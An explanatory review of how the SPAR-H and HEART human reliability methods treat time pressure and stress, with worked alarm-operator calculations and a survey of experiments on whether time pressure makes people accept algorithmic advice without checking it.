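# Time Pressure, Workload and Reliance on Algorithmic Recommendations in Human Reliability Analysis

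## How human reliability analysis counts time and stress

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, for use in a wider risk assessment. It developed mainly in nuclear power, where calculating accident risk requires failure rates for the operators as well as for the pumps and valves. Analysts now also use it in aviation, rail, health care, chemical processing and offshore engineering. The result is usually a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions. The analyst typically starts from a base value for the kind of task and adjusts it for circumstances such as the time available, stress, and the quality of the training and displays.

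Many operators now make decisions with advice from an algorithm. Someone who is short of time or busy with other tasks may accept that advice without checking it, but researchers disagree about how reliably this happens. The disagreement is relevant to two widely used methods, the American SPAR-H and the British HEART. In both, a shortage of time multiplies the chance of error by a number from a table, and so does stress.

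### An alarm and a recommendation

Suppose an operator in a power plant's control room gets an alarm reporting a possible coolant leak. Next to the alarm, an algorithm displays a recommendation to dismiss it or escalate it to the shift supervisor. The operator can press the recommended button immediately, or first open the raw sensor readings, compare them with the last hour's trend and form a judgment. Checking takes three minutes on average and at least two, and the operator has two minutes. Two other alarms are sounding, and a technician is calling on the radio.

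The operator is under time pressure, meaning that the time available is short relative to the time the task requires. The same two-minute limit would be generous for a check that took twenty seconds. Workload is the total demand that all current tasks place on the operator, which here includes the other alarms, the radio call and the possible leak. It can be high even without a deadline. In everyday use, stress means felt strain, but SPAR-H uses the term for any undesirable condition that gets in the operator's way. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) includes mental stress, excessive workload, heat, noise and radiation under the term.

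Reliance means following automated advice, such as pressing the button an algorithm recommends. It is measured by what people do, regardless of how much they say they trust the system. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, as when an operator dismisses an alarm on the algorithm's recommendation but the leak is real. If there is no leak, dismissing the alarm is harmless, even if the operator never looked at the readings.

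The resulting errors are called automation bias, and they take two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by dismissing the real leak. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because no advice comes, as when the algorithm fails to flag a leak that the readings plainly show.

A related term, complacency, describes the monitoring behind such errors. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some normative rate, and performs badly as a result. They also report the objection that the third part includes complacency's presumed effect in its definition, because complacency then counts only once an error has occurred. If the alarm operator accepts a hundred correct recommendations without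 checking them, there are no errors to find, and the habit becomes apparent only when the algorithm is wrong.

### The SPAR-H calculation

Gertman and colleagues set out the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H) method in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (NUREG/CR-6883), a 2005 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to simply deciding to act, and has a base error probability of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and has a base error probability of 0.001. According to *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), the developers calibrated these two rates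 against two older nuclear methods, THERP and ASEP.

The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the human error probability:

- available time
- stress and stressors
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- ergonomics, including the human-machine interface
- fitness for duty
- work processes

(HEART calls its version of these factors error-producing conditions, and IDHEAS, a newer family of methods from the same commission, calls them performance influencing factors.) Each performance shaping factor has several levels, each with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 is nominal and changes nothing, while a multiplier above 1 means the factor is a negative influence on performance. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to leave a factor at nominal unless they have enough information to judge it and it drives performance in the case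 at hand.

The levels for time and stress, for a plant at power, are these:

| Factor and level | Diagnosis | Multiplier | Action | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: inadequate | Too little to diagnose the problem | Failure certain | Too little to carry out the action | Failure certain |
| Time: barely adequate | About two-thirds of nominal | 10 | About equal to the time required | 10 |
| Time: nominal | Enough on average | 1 | Somewhat more than the minimum | 1 |
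| Time: extra | One to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 |
| Time: expansive | Over twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 |
| Stress: extreme | Performance of most people deteriorates drastically | 5 | Same | 5 |
| Stress: high | Above the level that supports good performance | 2 | Same | 2 |
| Stress: nominal | Conducive to good performance | 1 | Same | 1 |

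Both factors also have a level for insufficient information, with a multiplier of 1.

Time can therefore change the estimated error probability much more than stress can. Excluding the level at which failure is certain, the time multiplier varies a thousandfold and the stress multiplier only fivefold. Some of the other six factors can outweigh both. For diagnosis, missing procedures or misleading instruments carry a multiplier of 50, low experience 10, highly complex tasks and degraded fitness 5 each, and poor work processes 2. The method treats failure as certain if the person is unfit for duty.

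The two favourable levels of available time for diagnosis require more than 30 minutes, and the alarm gives the operator two. The time factor can therefore take only three values: nominal, ten times worse than nominal, or certain failure. Small differences in the estimate can move the case between these values, so Whaley and colleagues caution analysts against overly precise estimates.

The definition of "barely adequate" time has changed. For diagnosis, the 2005 report sets it at two-thirds of the average time. In 2011, Whaley and colleagues set it at exactly the time required, with no margin. The two minutes available in the alarm example meet both definitions, because they are two-thirds of the three-minute average and also the least time in which anyone could check. But if checking took at least two and a half minutes, the two-thirds rule alone would still suggest a multiplier of 10,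 while the 2011 definition would make the time inadequate and failure certain.

Stress is harder to rate because its levels are defined by descriptions rather than a ratio. Examples of high stress include unexpected alarms, anomalous readings, loud continuous noise and a threat to plant safety. Extreme stress tends to start suddenly and last, and people under it feel that their physical safety, self-esteem or professional standing is threatened. Whaley and colleagues accept that a little stress can improve performance, but analysts rate it as nominal, so the method gives no credit for it. They reserve the two higher levels for situations outside operators' experience or training.

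The guidance treats available time strictly as a comparison of the minutes available with the minutes needed, and counts any pressure the crew perceives as stress. An analyst could therefore easily count one deadline twice, first as short time and then as the stress it causes. Whaley and colleagues tell the analyst to minimize the effect of time on the stress rating once the time factor accounts for it. In the alarm case, a high stress rating should be based on the other alarms and the radio call rather than on the two-minute limit.

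Those same demands could also be assigned to another factor, because SPAR-H has no separate factor for workload. Excessive workload appears under stress, but diagnosing several events at once appears under complexity, where "moderately complex" has a multiplier of 2, the same as high stress. The analyst has to choose whichever factor is the real driver.

With barely adequate time and high stress, the diagnosis part of the alarm comes out as

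$$0.01 \times 10 \times 2 = 0.2$$

or one failure in five. Pressing the button adds very little. Whaley and colleagues recommend setting aside nominal time for the action first and giving diagnosis the rest, which leaves the action with a time multiplier of 1 and an error probability of 0.001 × 1 × 2 = 0.002. The method adds the two parts, for a total of 0.202. Almost all of the estimated risk lies in the judgment about the alarm.

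Now suppose that the operator also has less than six months of relevant experience, which adds a third negative factor with a multiplier of 10. The product becomes 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2, which cannot be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more negative factors. If N is the base error probability and C is the product of all the multipliers, then

$$\text{human error probability} = \frac{N \times C}{N \times (C - 1) + 1}$$

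Here N is 0.01 and C is 200, so the result is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67.

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 200 gives 200 to 99, which is again a probability of about 0.67. The probability stays below 1 however large the odds become.

Oddly, the correction applies only when there are three or more negative factors. It would have lowered the original two-factor case to about 0.17, but the rule leaves that case at 0.2. The correction also reduces the effect of double counting without removing it. If an analyst rated the other alarms under both stress and complexity, the product would be 0.4 for the same conditions in the control room. The corrected value would be about 0.29, nearly 50% above the proper figure of 0.2.

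### The HEART calculation

The British engineer Jerry Williams first proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. In *A data-based method for assessing and reducing human error*, Williams (1988) presented it as a tool for engineers to assess the likelihood and impact of human error and to improve the design of the whole system. HEART is not specific to nuclear plants.

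The analyst first matches the task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability, and then picks the error-producing conditions that apply. Baweja and colleagues count 38 of these conditions, with multipliers from 1.02 to 17. Unfamiliarity with the situation has the highest multiplier, at 17, followed by a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, at 11. Receiving more information than the operator can take in has a multiplier of 6, and high emotional stress originally had a multiplier of only 1.3.

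Unlike a SPAR-H multiplier, a HEART multiplier is a maximum. The analyst scales it by an assessed proportion between 0 and 1. With T for the error probability of the task type, M for each condition's multiplier and P for its assessed proportion, the formula is

$$\text{human error probability} = T \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[(M_i - 1) \times P_i + 1\right]$$

A proportion of 0 turns the bracket into 1, so the condition has no effect. A proportion of 1 gives the full multiplier.

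For the alarm, a reasonable task type is the routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs little skill, with a nominal probability of 0.02. Suppose that the analyst judges the shortage of time to apply at a proportion of 0.4 and the overload at 0.2. Then

- time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- overload: (6 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 2
- human error probability: 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.2

The result matches SPAR-H because of the inputs chosen, so the match is not evidence that the two methods agree. A proportion of 0.8 for the time shortage would give an error probability of 0.36. Both conditions at full strength would give 0.02 × 11 × 6 = 1.32, which the analyst would have to cap at 1.

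The choice of task type matters even more. HEART also has a type for fairly simple tasks done rapidly or with scant attention, with a nominal error probability of 0.09, which the same two conditions raise to 0.9. The description of that type already includes haste, so adding a shortage of time would probably count it twice, much as in SPAR-H.

It is not entirely clear what the assessed proportion measures. Baweja and colleagues describe it as essentially the likelihood that the condition is present, for example a 30% chance that it applies to the scenario. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, write of the proportion of the condition that applies when the person does the task, which sounds more like a degree. For the alarm, 40% could mean a 40% chance of having too little time, which describes a mixture of rushed and unhurried operators,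 or a shortage at 40% of its worst, which describes one operator who is somewhat rushed. The formula gives 5 in both cases.

Bell and Williams also reviewed the evidence for the multipliers. From about 25,000 papers and other sources, they kept the 180 that isolated one of the conditions, tested at least ten people per condition, used participants representative of working people and reported usable data on errors. They excluded reaction times because converting them to error rates requires further assumptions. For each condition, they looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using their own judgment about outliers.

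Of the 38 conditions, 32 kept their original multipliers. The multiplier for time pressure stayed at about 11, compared with about 1.4 for boredom. Bell and Williams raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2, based on only a few quantitative studies from the previous 30 years, with ratios from 1.02 to 2.2. The highest ratio compares more anxious people with less anxious ones, which is not quite the same as comparing a stressful situation with a calm one. They also added a condition for distraction and interruption, with a maximum multiplier of 4.

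An analyst could use either revision for the alarm operator. Replacing overload with emotional stress at its full revised value of 2 keeps the estimated error probability at 0.2, while the old value of 1.3 would have given 0.13. Distraction at a proportion of one-third also gives a factor of 2. The analyst can therefore count the other alarms and the radio call under at least three HEART factors, and chooses between them by interpreting the situation.

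In both methods, a severe shortage of time raises the chance of error more than stress does. A severe shortage of time multiplies that chance by about 10 in SPAR-H and by up to 11 in HEART, while stress multiplies it by 2 to 5 in SPAR-H and by up to 2 in the revised HEART. In both, the analyst multiplies the factors together as if they were independent, which simplifies any relations between them.

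### Right and wrong advice

Both calculations give the alarm operator a 0.2 chance of error, and neither includes a term for whether the algorithm's recommendation was right. Yet when an operator has no time to check a recommendation and simply follows it, whether the decision is correct depends entirely on the recommendation. An operator who accepts every recommendation unchecked will be wrong exactly as often as the algorithm. That might be one alarm in a hundred with a good system and thirty in a hundred with a poor one, but the worksheets would show 0.2 for both.

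An analyst who knew how good the advice was could partly account for its quality through other factors. In SPAR-H, the level for missing or misleading instruments includes faulty indications, and a wrong recommendation could plausibly count as one. Its multiplier of 50 would raise the error probability in the alarm example to 0.91 after correction. Clear confirming information can make a diagnosis "obvious", with a multiplier of 0.1, if the event is simple and the operators have met it before. That would lower the probability to 0.02. The multipliers for time and stress stay at 10 and 2 in both cases, so short time still makes the error probability ten times higher before any correction.

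HEART comes closer with one of its task types, responding correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system. Its nominal error probability is 0.00002, a thousandth of the value used above, and the same two conditions would raise it to 0.0002 for the alarm. But its description specifies that the automated system interprets the state of the plant accurately, and HEART has no matching type for an automated system that is sometimes wrong.

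To take the quality of the advice into account, an analyst would need three quantities that neither method lists separately. The advice error rate, *a*, is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The unchecked acceptance rate, *r*, is the share that the operator accepts without checking. The operator's own error rate, *e*, is the chance that the operator errs when checking the case. Time pressure could raise *e* by making the check hasty, and *r* by leaving no time to check. Researchers disagree mostly about *r*.

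## The view that pressure makes people accept advice without checking

Many researchers expect a shortage of time to raise *r*, the share of recommendations that people accept without checking. In the alarm example, this follows almost directly from the numbers, because the operator has two minutes for a check that takes three on average. The claim is more open to dispute when people still have time for some checking, as they do in most experiments that test it. The case for it draws on three mechanisms: accepting saves time, people start from the advice and stop adjusting early, and stress narrows the range of information they use.

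### Time saving, anchoring and narrowing

Accepting a recommendation takes a second or two, while checking it can take as long as doing the task unaided. This matters little to an operator with one case and plenty of time, but when there is a queue, checking one case leaves less time for the others. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that relying on the advice can then be sensible, as long as it is likely to be right. If people accept advice mainly to save time, those under pressure should search less, finish sooner, and follow right and wrong advice alike, since they have not looked closely enough to tell the two apart. The effect should be largest when the advice appears before they have done any work, because accepting it saves little time once they have worked out their own answer.

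An experiment on visual search supports part of this view. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people look for target letters in a simulated medical image, with or without a highly reliable decision aid, and tracked their search through mouse movements. People searched less under time pressure, and less when they had the aid. Time pressure worsened detection only for people without the aid, so those with it lost little by skipping part of the search. Even so, they always did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they cannot have accepted all its recommendations.

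In an older study of missile strike planning, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2010), participants matched missiles to missions, and the timing requirements changed towards the end. Under time pressure, participants called on the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Frequent calls are weak evidence of unchecked acceptance, because a planner can call up a suggestion and then examine it.

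Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one meets. On the usual account, people start from that information and adjust away from it, which takes effort, and they stop sooner when time is short. A recommendation can serve as the anchor if it appears before the person has formed a view. In that case, time pressure should bring final judgments closer to the advice, even among people who looked at the evidence. If people commit to an answer before they see the advice, their own answer becomes the anchor, and time pressure should leave them further from the advice. Consistent with this, a study by Cao and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, found that people usually relied on an AI less when they had less time to revise an initial answer after seeing its recommendation.

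Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested anchoring with AI-assisted predictions of students' performance. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people with less time adjusted less from the AI's prediction, while people with relevant knowledge adjusted more. The paper also cites research on consumer price judgments in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

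Stress can narrow what people take in. Swaroop and colleagues summarize research that links it to lower vigilance, a smaller working memory and less use of the available information. If the recommendation is a large button and the raw readings are two menus away, the operator is more likely to miss the readings. But narrowing need not favour the advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, lists rejecting correct solutions and delaying decisions among the possible effects of stress, along with overreliance on mental shortcuts. An operator who fixates on an alarm might not notice the recommendation. The prediction therefore depends on the display, because people under stress are likely to make less use of whatever is less prominent, including any explanation of the advice.

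In SPAR-H, an analyst would probably assign time saving and anchoring to the available time factor, and narrowing to the stress factor. Narrowing could also occur without a deadline.

### How far advice moves a judgment

Earlier results conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation under time limits, and a study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment involved 28 people who work with pathology samples (25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician). Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working detection model whose estimates were highly accurate on about half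 of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

A standard measure of how much advice moves people is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist moved 10 of the 20 points between the two initial estimates, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Overshooting to 45% gives 1.25, and moving away to 15% gives −0.25. If the initial estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

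Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

A final estimate of 30% still gives 0.5. Overshooting the advice to 45% now gives 25/30, or 0.83, and moving away from it to 15% gives 5/30, or 0.17. The variant therefore counts even a move away from the advice as slight reliance.

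On this measure, the average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict the final estimate from the person's own earlier estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the coefficient for the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

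The two-week gap makes both results harder to interpret. A pathologist who gives a slightly different answer the second time will appear to have put some weight on the advice. The countdown also raised the average error of unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. If it made those estimates more erratic as well, they would predict the final estimates less well, and a regression could then shift weight to the AI even though people treated its advice exactly as before. Some of the increase may therefore be noise.

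The increase is also modest. The countdown added about 0.06 to the weight. In the same data, each step up in experience, such as from under five years to between five and ten, was associated with a decrease of about the same size. The extra reliance did no obvious harm on average. With the AI's help, the mean error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues then counted the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the share that direct DNA sequencing requires, and treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, people switched sides to agree with the AI, which was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Of the 38 harmful switches, 19 were among the 280 estimates made under the countdown and 19 were among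 the 280 made without it, or about 7% each. But the final estimates in these 38 cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the person was wrong from the start. The share would be higher among cases in which the person was right at first and the AI's advice was wrong.

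People gave the advice more weight but did not make this kind of mistake more often. These results are compatible because a small shift in an estimate changes a decision only near the threshold. For the pathologist who starts at 20% and sees advice of 40%, a weight of 0.48 gives a final estimate of 29.6% and a weight of 0.54 gives 30.8%. Both are above the 25% threshold, so the decision is the same.

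This matters for human reliability analysis because SPAR-H and HEART estimate the probability of failure. Based on the overturned judgments alone, the countdown would get a multiplier of 1 for this kind of error. Larger errors would matter instead in the part of the risk assessment that deals with consequences. The alarm operator can only dismiss the alarm or escalate it, so giving the advice slightly more weight would change the outcome only when the operator was already close to undecided.

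The evidence that the errors grew is weak. There were 19 cases in each condition, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, so the difference of 8.4 points is only about 1.35 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report that the weight on advice within the overturned cases was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. The extra weight of 0.07 could hardly explain most of the increase in error, because it would move the final estimate by only 3.5 points even if the initial estimate and the advice were 50 points apart.

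The equal counts are also weak evidence, because nineteen cases on each side would not be surprising even if the countdown had made such errors 50% more common. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting, and a separate countdown for each image may not reproduce that pressure.

### When the advice comes first

Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembled working through a queue. Participants recruited online played doctors who had to treat as many sick aliens as possible in 20 minutes. Each alien was a logic puzzle, which participants solved by applying a set of rules to the symptoms to find the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. To create time pressure, the experiment used one on-screen clock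 for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could continue treating that alien.

Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before they answered. Others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. A third group got a random mix of puzzles with advice at the start, puzzles with advice after a first answer, and puzzles with no advice. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

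In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. In the second, 316 people had the clocks either throughout or not at all. Both experiments also included people who never saw any advice. The overreliance rates were:

| Assistance | First experiment, no clocks | First experiment, clocks | Second experiment, no clocks | Second experiment, clocks |
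|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

The only significant increase was from 41% to 59%, among people who saw the advice first in the second experiment (p = 0.008). The corresponding increase in the first experiment was much smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Time saving explains the second experiment fairly well. The clocks cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds when the advice came first, but only from 79 to 55 when people had to answer first. Anchoring also predicts more overreliance when the advice comes first, but it implies less when people answer first, and the overreliance rate rose slightly in that condition. The rate fell in the mixture. Swaroop and colleagues found that people without the clocks overrelied more on advice that appeared only some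 of the time, and that the clocks removed this difference.

Participants earned 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for a valid but inferior one. Despite the extra overreliance, the clocks lowered the average score only from 0.77 to 0.74 when the advice came first, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.51 without any AI. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 0.70, so people under pressure were still adding something of their own.

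The overreliance rate also differs from *r* because it counts participants who checked that an inferior medicine worked but stopped before finding the better one. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same puzzles and analysed inferior and wrong recommendations separately. In its first experiment, the less reliant half of the participants copied inferior recommendations about 58% of the time but wrong ones only 22% of the time, which suggests that many of them were checking. Some of the rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% may therefore reflect shorter checks, and *r* may have risen by less.

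Everyone in the 2025 experiments worked under time pressure, so the experiments cannot show its effect, but they do show how much reliance varies among people under the same pressure. Swaroop and colleagues included questions with deliberately wrong advice, and from a participant's answers to two of them they could predict with 92% accuracy whether that person belonged to the more reliant half. People in that half reported putting in less effort. They also reported feeling significantly less pressure among the 147 participants in the first experiment, although the difference was weaker among the 526 in the second. If strain made people accept advice, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps accepting the recommendations made the deadline less stressful.

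In the first of the two earlier experiments, people who began without the clocks behaved differently once they had worked with them, and they stayed fast after the clocks were removed. Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each person only one condition in the second experiment. Practice could explain part of the change, since people had also done more puzzles by the later blocks.

If the habit is real, SPAR-H could miss it, because the analyst rates the time available for the event under study. An operator who learned on hurried shifts to accept recommendations without checking them could keep doing so on a quiet shift, for which the analyst would rate the time as nominal and apply a multiplier of 1.

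### Explaining the advice

If people under pressure accept advice because checking takes too long, advice that is easier to check should help. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested this by having participants assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants decided after either 25 or 12 seconds. Some displays were more transparent, giving more information about the reasoning behind the advice.

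When they had 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy and raised trust and perceived usability, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time. An analyst who gave a transparent display a better ergonomics rating in SPAR-H would therefore have no reason to reduce the time multiplier as well.

Accuracy in this task means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. It can fall because people accept more wrong advice (overreliance) or because they reject more right advice (underreliance). The lower accuracy at 12 seconds could therefore reflect a higher *r*, but it could also reflect people judging the advice more carelessly.

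*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later paper from the same line of research, reports that the transparent display in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment made people more inclined to agree with the advice. The display helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject incorrect advice, so it helped less in the cases where overreliance causes errors.

Narrowing could explain why transparency failed to repair the effect of time pressure, because hurried people may not take in the additional information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) gives this idea some support, finding that people's use of such information may depend on how well they can control their attention. A simpler possibility is that people save time by not reading the additional information. But in the later experiment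 on uncrewed vehicles, where everyone had up to 25 seconds, people decided faster with the more transparent display. Better evidence for narrowing would be a benefit from transparency that shrank as the time limit got shorter.

### When getting the advice takes time

A large recent experiment goes against the view. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Just under half of them had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

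People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with a time limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%). The limit also lowered the share of correct answers on a puzzle that each person had to solve without the chatbot, from 46.9% to 32.6%, so the own error rate, *e*, rose from about 53% to 67%.

One possible reply is that the chatbot took time to use. Participants had to open it, ask a question and read the answer within the 30 seconds, whereas an alarm operator already has the recommendation on the screen. Participants also consulted the chatbot slightly less often under the limit, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9% without it. Shaw and Nave also counted an answer as wrong if time ran out, which may have made people under the limit appear to follow the chatbot less often than they did.

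This reply does not fully defend the time-saving account. Once someone has the chatbot's answer, copying it is still quicker than checking it. People with 30 seconds therefore had more reason to copy than people with no limit, but they did not copy wrong answers more often.

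## The view that pressure does not reliably increase reliance

Accepting the advice is only one way to save time. The alarm operator could also skim the sensor readings, look at two of them instead of six, or go with a first impression, perhaps that this alarm is usually false. Any of these would raise the operator's own error rate, *e*, without raising the unchecked acceptance rate, *r*. Going with a first impression could even lower *r*, because the operator would then disregard the recommendation. This is consistent with Shaw and Nave's finding that puzzle solvers under a time limit made more errors of their own but did not copy more wrong answers. Researchers who take this view agree that pressure makes people worse at the task, but they doubt that people reliably respond by relying more on the advice.

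### Advice before or after the inspection

Much of the evidence comes from simulated luggage screening. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had participants inspect X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 seconds for some images and 9 seconds for others. Some participants worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in one experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the other.

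When the advice came first, time pressure worsened performance whether or not people had an aid. When the inspection came first, pressure worsened performance only for people without an aid. Pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The advice-first result is awkward for the time-saving and anchoring accounts, which both predict the most reliance in exactly that arrangement. An aid is as accurate at 4.5 seconds as at 9, so people who leaned on a highly reliable one should have lost less to the deadline than people working alone. How much less depends on *r*. If people accept a share *r* of the recommendations unchecked and judge the remaining cases themselves, then

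$$\text{error rate} = r \times a + (1 - r) \times e$$

Suppose that the aid is wrong 5% of the time, and that people working alone are wrong 15% of the time with 9 seconds and 25% with 4.5 seconds. If *r* is 0.5, people with the aid are wrong 10% of the time with 9 seconds. If *r* stays at 0.5 under pressure, their error rate rises by 5 points to 15%, half the increase for people working alone. It would rise by the full 10 points if *r* fell to 0.25, and would not rise at all if *r* increased to 0.75.

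Taken literally, the results show that pressure reduced reliance on the highly reliable aid when the advice came first and increased it when the inspection came first. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a drop in performance is hard to distinguish from one half its size, and the formula assumes that people accept advice on easy and hard images alike. Still, there was no sign in the advice-first experiment that people relied on the aid more under pressure.

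Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite this research as a sign that pressure may cause overreliance, noting that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. But this agreement would support the claim about pressure only if it were more frequent at the shorter deadline than at the longer one.

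### Measuring how much people search

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) showed participants a whole X-ray for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. Participants then used the mouse to move a small window that revealed about 6% of the image at a time, and the software recorded the percentage each person uncovered before deciding. This method measures checking directly, so it can show when people accept advice without checking it, even if the advice is right and nobody makes an error. However, it removes peripheral vision, which people normally use when they search.

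The 45 participants, all novices, looked for guns and knives in 240 images, half of them with an aid. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. The aid's verdict appeared before the image and stayed on the screen during the search. In each block of 60 images, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one threat, so it was right 85% of the time.

Rieger and colleagues found that pressure lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, and that people did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). Both pressure and the aid reduced how much of a bag people searched when it contained no threat. If pressure had made people rely on the aid's verdict instead of their own search, the aid should have reduced searching most in the group under pressure. They found no such interaction between pressure and the aid on any measure, including search, accuracy and response time.

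The kinds of error people made also fit the sceptical view. Under time pressure, people became less willing to report a threat, and their misses increased more than their false alarms. Greater reliance on the aid should have made them more willing to report one, because most of the aid's errors were false alarms. Some of the reluctance may come from the scoring, which counted running out of time as reporting no threat.

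The study has two weaknesses that could have hidden an increase in reliance. One is that the hurried group was right about as often as the aid (83.7% and 85%). When *a* and *e* are nearly equal, the error rate hardly depends on *r*, so people could have accepted far more advice without visibly changing overall accuracy. The search data do not have this problem.

The other weakness is that Rieger and colleagues excluded three of the 24 people assigned to the 5-second limit. In the second half of the experiment, these three either gave no answers or decided without uncovering any of the image. Anyone who answered without looking while the aid was on may have been following it, which is the behaviour in question, or may have given up.

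The later letter-search experiments by Rieger and Manzey suggest, by contrast, that pressure does increase reliance. Pressure harmed detection only among people without the aid, whether the time limit changed from image to image or from block to block. People also searched less under pressure and with the aid, and Rieger and Manzey conclude from this that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking it. The search data alone would not show that pressure increased this habit, because people under pressure search less even when they have no advice to follow. The detection results are better evidence because, by the formula above, *r* has probably risen if pressure makes people worse on their own but no worse with the aid.

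### Pressure before and after the advice appears

A single deadline can shorten both the time for forming a judgment and the time for weighing the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately. Participants did a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task. In both, they gave an initial answer without help, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer.

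Shortening the time before the initial answer affected reliance differently in the two tasks. Swaroop and colleagues summarize the study as showing that reliance could go up or down depending on the task and on when the pressure came. The time after the suggestion had a clearer effect, with people more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to decide. They generally kept their initial answers, so switching to the AI's answer took time. Cao and colleagues add that people kept more control over the decision when the task engaged them in logical reasoning.

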